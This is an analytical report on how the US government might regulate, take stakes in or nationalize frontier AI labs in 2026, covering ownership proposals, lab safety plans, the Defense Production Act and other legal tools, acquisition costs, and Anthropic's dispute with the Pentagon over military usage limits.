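Polls can easily make a takeover look more popular than it is, because people can worry about AI without wanting the government to take over the labs. Lichtenberg reports that Republican strategists saw growing unease about AI in their polling of Trump's supporters, but he gives no figures. To test the forecast, pollsters would have to ask separately whether people worry about AI, whether they want it to slow down, whether officials should be able to block a dangerous model, and whether the government should own the companies. A voter who trusts neither Sam Altman nor the federal government could want dangerous models blocked and still oppose having civil servants run OpenAI.

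Public support for government ownership of AI companies would depend heavily on how pollsters worded the question. They could describe the same bill by asking "Should Americans receive a share of AI profits?" or "Should the government take half of the leading AI companies?"

The November midterms are only slightly more informative. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* argues that sweeping Democratic victories, together with growing concern about security and jobs, have made safety legislation more likely. That is a reasonable view of what Congress might now pass. But people vote for many reasons, so the results don't show how many voters wanted an AI regulator, let alone a state-owned lab.

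### The case for public ownership

In June, Sanders made the most concrete proposal. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint directors and pay dividends to ordinary Americans. Sanders also wants the government to use this position to block decisions that could harm the public. The bill would amount to a takeover if the fund used its votes to overrule management, even though private investors would keep the other half of the stock.

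On 5 June, a few days after Sanders announced the bill, President Trump said that the public might become a partner in the AI companies. Lichtenberg treats this as an endorsement of Sanders's premise, but the two plans differ greatly on control. Officials had discussed voluntary share transfers, with the returns going to public purposes such as household dividends. This could leave every decision about training and release with the company. Public ownership would serve here to calm fear. Trump explained that if Americans benefited from AI, "they're going to like it better". Altman had pitched a government stake to Trump as early as 2025.

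Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, by contrast, doubt that the industry will be profitable. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are nearly as good. If investors give up on OpenAI and Anthropic, they want the government to nationalize the companies and run their research and product development as national laboratories and their computing as a utility, like water or electricity.

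Schneier and Sanders' proposal depends on a collapse that has not happened. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The sale doesn't prove the company will make money for long, but for now it removes the conditions under which they would act.

Ackerman wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to confiscate the AI companies without compensation and without waiting for a collapse. He first made this argument in a column for the news outlet Zeteo on 30 October, and restated it on 2 November after readers took it for a bailout. He calls control of AI a "sovereignty question". He also complains that the labs are embedding themselves in the security state, so a secure project under the Pentagon, as Aschenbrenner imagined it, would probably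 not satisfy him.

Nationalization has also come up on the right, in a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but mentioning it in a draft shows much less support than voting for it would.

Karp thinks his fellow executives are complacent. In June he told the technology talk show TBPN that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize". Wilkins reports in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* that Karp made a related argument in March, saying that if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military, it would bring nationalization on itself. He advises the industry to boast less about layoffs and work with the armed forces, which would serve his interests as the head of a defence contractor. His remarks are still useful evidence of how worried executives had become by mid-2026, though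 not of how Congress would vote.

None of the main advocates of public ownership bases the case on beating China. Senator Sanders wants to share wealth and power, Schneier and Nathan Sanders want a public service, and Ackerman wants to end the control of a few rich men. In Schneier and Nathan Sanders's article, Chinese labs appear mainly as competitors whose free models push down prices. In the forecast, fear and rivalry produce a single demand for a national project, but the people who campaigned for nationalization in 2026 would mostly run the labs for purposes other than the race.

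### The case against it

Thierer rejects every version of state ownership, including Trump's. He uses "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing, not control without ownership. He mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approach or business will succeed, and that people find out through competition. A government that co-owned the labs would have to choose on political grounds which firms to support and which methods to develop.

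This is a good argument against letting officials choose products. It is less persuasive about catastrophic risk, because a satisfied customer doesn't bear the harm a model may do to other people. Thierer partly allows for this by preferring broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. He therefore accepts some rules for the industry, and he disagrees with moderate regulators less than his talk of "AI socialism" suggests.

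Sacks worries more about what a government would do with the technology. He warns that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He thinks a government could use a central AI to rewrite history, watch citizens on a vast scale and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. America would then have a Chinese-style social credit system, even though it had beaten China in the race. He blames the labs' leaders for the danger because they advertised AI's risks without explaining its benefits, and he joked that he could almost support the Sanders plan "as a stupidity tax".

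A government could commit most of the abuses Sacks fears without owning the labs, through secret contracts or informal pressure, so opposing state shareholdings would only partly protect citizens. Still, his argument gives conservatives who dislike the AI companies a reason to dislike a government takeover even more.

### What the government did

The federal response began with the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, which requested a voluntary 30-day review. Trump had dropped an earlier draft a few weeks before. Lichtenberg describes that draft as reportedly stronger, but The Cairo Review describes only slight changes between the two.

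The summer's breaches did not change this approach. On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies and said they had signed an accord on safety. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and self-policing. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), Trump also signed an order that day directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents. The change in wording gave the government no new power over the labs.

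On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the federal government's role. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon research head Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is a member. Sacks, a declared opponent of nationalization, contributes to the task force's advice from outside the government.

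The group's reported tasks are more modest than a government project, even though a spy chief leads it and senior Pentagon officials are involved. It is to consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. It must also examine the dangers of too much regulation. Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, expects rules to develop through dialogue and points to the way financial regulators manage risk. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the effort lacked a durable strategy with congressional authority. Her objection is fair, since the next president could quickly dissolve the group.

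The brief restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that this administration will sometimes do more than ask. But none of its general measures requires labs to get permission before training or releasing a model.

### What the labs asked for

In June, Dario Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government was too slow, comparing legislators to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. By September, he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer.

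He turned this into a programme for Congress on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because the benefits are so large. But he wants legislation with five elements, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out in detail:

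- Frontier companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a new model or use it internally, as well as before its release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
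- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with much the same access as employees, on the pattern of bank supervision.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- The agency would set capability thresholds and stop companies from training or deploying models beyond them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no numbers for these thresholds.

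Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that individual states could exceed, whereas OpenAI's June framework would have barred states from adding their own rules. He also wants companies to remain liable in civil courts for harm. That liability is relevant to Ackerman's angriest charge, which is about a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, the draft would have regulators block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman calls this permission to kill up to 50. His reading is harsh, because a threshold for blocking a model doesn't make smaller harms legal, but Anthropic is helping to choose that threshold.

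Amodei's plan would let the state overrule a lab on both training and release. That meets the strict test for soft nationalization, so Amodei, who heads a frontier lab, was asking for a kind of takeover. It would be very different from Aschenbrenner's Project, because the companies would remain separate, private and in competition. Amodei compares the arrangement to the rules for aviation and medicines.

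Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes gives up money for safety, but argues that it encourages others to race by racing to set an example. A law would at least bind Anthropic's competitors too, which is a good public argument for passing one and also gives Anthropic a commercial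 reason to want it.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. They write that the wish to keep people in charge is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They worry that even a system with perfectly good aims could exceed human understanding so far that nobody could control it. They would raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it crossed each threshold. Altman admits in an accompanying post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that the idea is high-level and that "the details will matter a lot".

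OpenAI's proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of ten means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity is inexpensive to measure and varies continuously, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore build a much more capable system with little change in perplexity.

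The larger gap in OpenAI's plan is political. The plan relies on agreement among the labs, gives governments no particular role, and does not say who would check compliance or punish a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing what its rivals are doing, which is a strong argument for an outside inspector. Yet Altman did not ask for one, even though he said in March that it might be better if AGI were a government project, which he thought unlikely for now.

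### Takeover and its rivals

So far, the evidence fits the prediction that public fear leads to nothing binding much better than the claim that it leads to takeover. Mythos, the Hugging Face breach and months of anger about jobs produced a voluntary review, a voluntary accord and a task force. Defenders of the takeover forecast can reasonably reply that these are early steps, and that Aschenbrenner expected a government project only after a much worse shock. The 2026 incidents were intrusions and warnings, so they are weak evidence of what a president would do after an attack that killed thousands.

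Regulation now has better prospects than it did in June, because the Democrats won and the head of one frontier lab is asking for it. A small slowdown has already begun. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has postponed its next model. Some members of Congress want to make a slowdown compulsory. In September Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid superintelligent systems, pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. The government would then decide whether such systems could be built at all, without running a lab itself.

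Within four months, Sanders proposed both public ownership and a ban. A government could do both, but public ownership could make it less willing to restrain the labs, even if fear of them had helped bring that ownership about. Sanders told voters in June that the public fund would grow if AI companies kept growing rapidly. Once households relied on dividends from the fund, a pause would cost them money, and politicians might find it harder to order one.

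Rivalry with China has so far worked against the demands for control that fear creates. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and Amodei gives the same concern as a reason not to stop AI development altogether. In 2026 the administration used the rivalry as a reason to resist those demands, whereas the forecast treats fear and rivalry as both increasing support for government control. Both would do so if voters came to fear Chinese AI more than American AI, or if officials decided that a state project would be both safer and faster.

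Congress will consider the alternatives first. Negotiators are trying to attach three export-control bills that Amodei supports to defence legislation that must pass before the end of 2026. Amodei's five principles will probably have to wait for the new Congress in January. Any bill would then need either the signature of the president, who has said regulation should not stifle AI, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

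## The legal and financial means of taking control

A president who didn't want to wait for new legislation would have to use existing laws. Congress wrote most of them for steel, uranium, patents and foreign bank accounts, and some apply to a frontier lab better than others. Those that can be used quickly mostly let the government block something, such as a sale or an export. Forcing a company to build something, or taking it from its owners, is much harder.

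### Buying, asking and blacklisting

A contract is the mildest means of control. Any government department that buys a model can set conditions, such as which uses the seller must allow and where the model will run. The department needs no new authority to do this and can change its terms at the next renewal. But a contract binds only a company that signs it, and the sums are small for frontier labs. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By the following May, Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion, according to Lichtenberg, and the full $200 million would be less than half of one percent of that revenue.

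The government can also demand information. As The Cairo Review recounts, President Biden used a 2023 executive order under the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule for regular reports. Presidents can therefore quickly create or cancel reporting duties by executive order. The Federal Trade Commission can separately order companies to file reports, as it did in January 2024 to examine OpenAI's and Anthropic's deals with the big cloud companies, but neither power lets officials forbid a training run.

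A supply-chain risk designation is harsher. One statute lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, and a 2018 law gives civilian agencies similar powers. Officials must find that milder measures are not reasonably available and notify Congress, but they can act within days. The supplier can lose much more than the government contract if defence contractors also stop using its products. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, after threatening to use the Defense Production Act against it.

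Designation is a flawed means of control because it deprives the government of the product it wanted. The legal definition also concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. An American company that openly refuses a contract term doesn't fit that description very well.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

People often cite the Defense Production Act (DPA) in this debate, but it does less than they tend to assume. The Congressional Research Service report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the DPA's three surviving parts. Title I lets the president put government orders first and allocate scarce goods. Title III lets him pay companies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and several other powers, including the power to set up voluntary agreements between companies.

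Under Title I, the government can issue a priority order by attaching a rating to a contract. The company must normally accept the order and fill it before those of its other customers. Commerce Department regulations give it ten or fifteen working days to reply, depending on the rating. Wilful refusal is a crime, though the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. This power suits a shortage of computing capacity. In the spring of 2026, officials worried that Anthropic couldn't serve both its customers and the government. They could have used a rated order to require the company to serve the government first.

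In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab and expects a model obtained this way to fall behind the best closed competitors within three months.

The allocation power lets the president direct materials, services and facilities to chosen uses across an industry, not just under a single contract, so he could in principle reserve data-centre capacity for one lab. Presidents have rarely used it since the Cold War, though in April 2020 the government relied on it to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that he can't otherwise meet the defence need without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service treats these findings as a condition for using Title I at all, although the wording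 of the act ties them to control of a material's general distribution. The findings fit advanced chips well but models badly, because one more copy of a model leaves no less for anyone else.

Title I excludes employment contracts, so the president can't use it to conscript researchers. It also doesn't transfer ownership. Title II of the 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. Today's act therefore gives the president no clear power to force a company into the merger described in *AI 2027*.

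Title III of the DPA authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Its fund may carry over only $750 million from one year to the next, and purchases or subsidies of more than $50 million for a single industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for DPA activities, with large shares for chemicals, minerals and munitions. That amount could help build power stations or chip plants, but it would buy only about 2% of OpenAI at the valuation the company was seeking in September.

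The voluntary agreements in Title VII may be the most useful part of the Defense Production Act for AI. Companies that cooperate under one get a defence against antitrust suits. President Trump invoked this power for munitions makers in June 2026, and CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quotes a Pentagon official who wanted the companies to solve shared supply problems together. Labs could use the same mechanism to exchange security information, or perhaps to agree on the slower pace that Amodei wants. However, it is poorly suited to emergencies. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that the munitions effort had taken nine months to develop, and any company can stay out.

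### An act that keeps expiring

The DPA's coercive powers were still in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. They had lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025. A draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December, and Trump signed the stopgap funding law on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. On 8 October, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million in Title III money for refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026), so the administration clearly regarded the act as still in force.

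Another lapse in the Defense Production Act would leave some of the government's powers in place. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts during a lapse, but can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating. The government could therefore prepare for a lapse by signing rated contracts with the labs in advance. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists voluntary agreements among the provisions exempt from the expiration deadline.

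Congress may also narrow the act. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend it to September 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public-health emergencies. That is a modest restraint, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves, but it would let a lab argue in court that an order for its software did not address the emergency.

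### Ordering a model that does not exist

jhallard considers a thought experiment in which a lab sells the Pentagon a model that refuses certain requests, and the Pentagon orders a version that doesn't. The refusals come from the model's weights, not from a filter around it, so the lab can't switch them off and has to train a different model. jhallard, who disclaims any legal expertise, thinks it unclear whether the law can compel a company to make new products, even ones as well defined as masks or ventilators. A language model is a harder case because officials can't specify exactly what the training should produce.

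The Commerce Department's regulations give a lab some grounds for rejecting a rated order. A company may reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, which a lab could cite against a demand for a retrained model. It may also reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, which a lab could use to defend its usage policy. A third ground covers items that a company makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for them in two years. This might protect a model that the lab uses internally and has never released. But the department could rewrite these rules, and government lawyers would argue that removing a few of a model's refusals changes the specification of an existing product. That argument is respectable when the retraining takes a small fraction of the original effort, but much weaker if officials want a new model with new abilities.

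Two past cases raised similar questions, but neither settled whether the government has this power. In March 2020 Trump invoked the DPA to make the carmaker General Motors accept orders for ventilators. General Motors was already preparing to build them with a specialist firm, so it had little reason to sue. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order under a 1789 law telling Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, partly by arguing that forcing it to write code amounted to forcing it to speak. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case.

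Apple's argument rests on the First Amendment, which protects free speech and limits the government's power to compel it. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects computer source code. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as expression. A lab that writes principles for its model and trains the model to follow them could argue that it is making similar editorial choices.

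The government has good replies. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, and the Supreme Court left open how its reasoning applies when an AI system makes the choices. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The order's purpose would probably matter too. Almost any judge would see compelled speech in an order that made every public chatbot repeat official opinions, but an order for a classified tool that sorts intercepted messages looks more like a purchase of equipment.

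### Export controls and secrecy

Export controls are among the government's fastest tools. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends a listed technology abroad, and it can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, without a public rule. It did this to Nvidia in August 2022. The export control statute also exempts these decisions from most of the usual procedures for making rules and challenging them in court.

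The Biden administration first applied export controls to model weights in January 2025, in a rule that covered the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply, but the legal authority for it remains. A new rule could stop a lab from placing its weights in a foreign data centre. It could also limit foreign employees' access to the weights, because the law can count showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California as an export.

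Export licence rules don't determine what a lab trains or what it sells at home. Published information generally falls outside the controls, so they give officials little control over a model whose weights anyone can download. A customer in Jakarta who sends questions to a model in Virginia never receives the weights, and the Commerce Department has traditionally not treated such remote access as an export. The rules can still deprive a company of foreign business, which gives officials a threat to use in negotiations about other things.

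Secrecy law is a limited means of controlling a lab. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention that might harm national security. The order lasts a year, the government can renew it, and the inventor has a right to compensation. But the act works through patent applications, so a lab can avoid it by keeping its methods as trade secrets. The executive order that governs ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A lab's private research doesn't qualify unless the lab takes on government work.

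Congress removed that limit once, for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about their design secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and gave the government a monopoly on fissile material. The 1954 version let private companies build reactors under licence but kept the secrecy rule. In 1979 the government used that rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, and the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

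A president can't extend this regime to AI without a new law from Congress, which would have trouble defining what the law covers. Few people design hydrogen bombs, but the methods behind frontier models overlap with the ordinary work of software companies and universities around the world. A law that covered only the weights of the largest models and a few training techniques would be easier to defend, although the techniques might become public within a year.

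### Emergency powers and the steel mills

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze property and block transactions once he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He can do this within a day. A lab is vulnerable mainly through its foreign investors, customers and suppliers, whom the president could target. The act doesn't let him run an American company, and it allows confiscation only of property belonging to foreigners who took part in hostilities or an attack against the United States. It also exempts informational materials, which helped defeat Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act doesn't authorize tariffs, so the current justices are evidently willing to enforce its limits.

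The remaining option is seizure, for which the leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman faced a strike that he thought would cut off steel for weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and less than eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do it.

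Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion supplied the test that courts still use:

- The president's power is greatest when he acts with the authorization of Congress.
- If Congress has been silent, he acts in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome depends on circumstances.
- His power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and he can then rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him alone.

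Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. Truman had a lawful route in Title II of the DPA, which was still in force, but his lawyers told the Court that it was too cumbersome for the crisis.

A president who seized a lab today would be in a worse position than Truman on that point, since Title II is gone. He might argue that Congress has never considered the seizure of an AI company, which would put him in the zone of twilight. He could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court deferred to a president whose actions resembled those Congress had allowed. The labs would answer that Congress once granted a power to requisition property, let it lapse, and has renewed the rest of the act dozens of times without restoring it.

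The Selective Service Act, best known for the military draft, still lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses. The government must pay compensation, but the president wouldn't need a new act of Congress. The provision covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for military use. No court has decided whether an AI model qualifies. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't obviously do so, but a model that a lab built for the Pentagon might.

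jhallard thinks arguments like these matter less than lawyers suppose, because a government that is frightened enough will rewrite the law. That is largely right about Congress. A statute authorizing seizure would move the president into Jackson's first group and leave the labs with constitutional claims about speech and property. It is less persuasive about a president acting alone, since Truman had a war and a looming strike and still lost. Speed might help a modern president more than it helped Truman, however. The steel companies got their mills back. A court could order the government to return a lab's weights and delete its copies, but it would struggle to make officials forget what they had learned from them.

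### What ownership would cost

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", usually market value, when it takes private property for public use. Besides buildings and computers, this can cover trade secrets, which the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) can be property. The government doesn't have to pay in advance if owners have a reliable way to claim the money later. Courts tend to disregard a fall in price caused by the planned taking, so the government usually can't pay less by driving the price down first.

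Buying OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $3.15 trillion, more than twice the largest annual defence budget that any president has proposed. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). The record defence request, for the 2027 fiscal year, totalled about $1.45 trillion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, and Congress had not approved it.

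| | Whole company | 9.9% stake | 5% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at $1.4 trillion | $1,400 billion | $139 billion | $70 billion |
| Anthropic, at $1.75 trillion | $1,750 billion | $173 billion | $87.5 billion |
| Both | $3,150 billion | $312 billion | $157.5 billion |
| Both, as a share of the defence request | 217% | 22% | 11% |

These prices are uncertain. OpenAI's is the valuation it hoped to get from investors. Anthropic's value reached $2.01 trillion on the morning of its first trading day and fell by about $260 billion by the close, a drop larger than the price of a 5% stake in both companies. A real purchase would probably also require a premium, and at 25% the total for both companies would rise to about $3.9 trillion. The calculation leaves out the other American labs. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which was worth about $1.95 trillion in November.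 The government would have to separate these labs from their parent companies or buy the parent companies too.

If the government became a lab's owner, it would also take on the lab's losses. Lichtenberg, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. A temporary seizure might not avoid such losses. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court held the government liable for losses a coal mine made while under government control.

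### The Intel deal and a 5% stake

Small stakes are more realistic, and the administration has taken many. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the government held stakes in roughly 20 companies by June 2026. The best known is its stake in Intel. In August 2025 the government acquired about 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, paid from grants Intel was already due to receive. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority control of its chip factories.

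OpenAI has reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in the company. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, the stake would be worth $70 billion, nearly eight times what the government paid for about 10% of Intel and more than the $46 billion the administration requested for government-owned AI infrastructure. If OpenAI gave the shares away, taxpayers would pay nothing directly, and the other shareholders would bear the cost through dilution. The company would presumably expect something in return, perhaps help with its electricity supply or lighter regulation.

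The government would find it nearly impossible to buy 5% of Anthropic on the open market. The company sold 980 million shares in its listing, and 5% of the company is about 900 million shares. The government would have to buy about nine-tenths of the shares the public had just bought, or make a deal with the company or its early investors.

A 5% stake would give the government few votes for directors. Even a majority of the ordinary shares might not let it control a model's release, because a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and before its listing Anthropic gave a special trust the right to choose most of its directors.

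Congress is also growing wary of the Pentagon's equity investments. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, describes a Senate panel's plan to limit these investments, create an oversight board and require regular briefings. The House bill on the Defense Production Act (DPA) would also restrict the use of that act for equity investments. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Democrats, who take over both chambers in January, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon's contracts and investments under Trump.

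### Why control is cheaper than ownership

US Steel is a better precedent than Intel for a government that wants control. In June 2025 the Trump administration allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company in return for a "golden share". The share carries no claim on profits but lets the president veto certain decisions, including moving production abroad. A similar share in a frontier lab could carry a veto over the release of a model or the transfer of its weights, and the government would pay nothing for it. The administration could demand a share in US Steel because the law allowed it to block a foreign takeover. It has no equivalent power over an American lab with mostly American owners, but it could bargain with the export licences, building permits and government contracts that labs want.

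Compensation law also makes regulating a company cheaper for the government than buying it. The government owes full value for shares it takes, but usually owes nothing if regulation makes them fall. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and owners usually lose. If a licensing law cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, shareholders would lose $175 billion and the Treasury would pay little more than the inspectors' salaries. Buying a tenth of the company would cost the Treasury $175 billion.

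Control through regulation also avoids the hardest legal problem under *Youngstown* if Congress passes the rule. Without a statute, the president can still use contracts, export letters and supplier designations. These have a narrower legal basis, but he can use several at once, and a company may comply before a court decides whether any of them was lawful.

The one advantage ownership still has over regulation is that an owner who controls the board can replace managers who won't build the model it wants, although the researchers remain free to leave. A regulator can forbid a model but can't easily make reluctant managers build a different one. A government that only wants to prevent dangerous releases has little reason to pay $3 trillion for that advantage. The case for paying would be strongest if officials wanted to choose the research programme themselves and the labs refused to cooperate.

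## Two disputes of 2026 over who decides: Anthropic's military limits and Fable 5

In February 2026, Anthropic rejected the terms that the Pentagon wanted for the company's Claude models. The government tried to make Anthropic accept them, but did not buy any of its shares. In June, officials also restricted access to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's public models. Court filings, which include emails between the negotiators, document the first dispute in unusual detail, but much of the second remains classified or disputed.

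### A contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and found no sign that officials considered the company a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. By March 2026, Claude was the only AI system running in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*.

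Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had handed over a model, it couldn't alter the model, shut it down or see what the Pentagon typed into it.

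In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, so the demand also applied to Anthropic's competitors.

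The disagreement was about uses that are legal but that Anthropic thought dangerous. For example, an agency can lawfully buy some location records from data brokers, and a model could combine millions of them into profiles of people not suspected of anything. Anthropic told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. It defended the limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which mistakes kill people. A better model would therefore strengthen the objection to surveillance, though it might weaken the one to autonomous weapons.

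### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

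Judge Lin later saw a contradiction in these threats, since the DPA would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation would treat it as a danger. The threats are not quite as inconsistent as she suggests, because an army can depend on a supplier it doesn't trust. But a government that really feared sabotage would be unlikely to force a company it suspected to keep supplying it.

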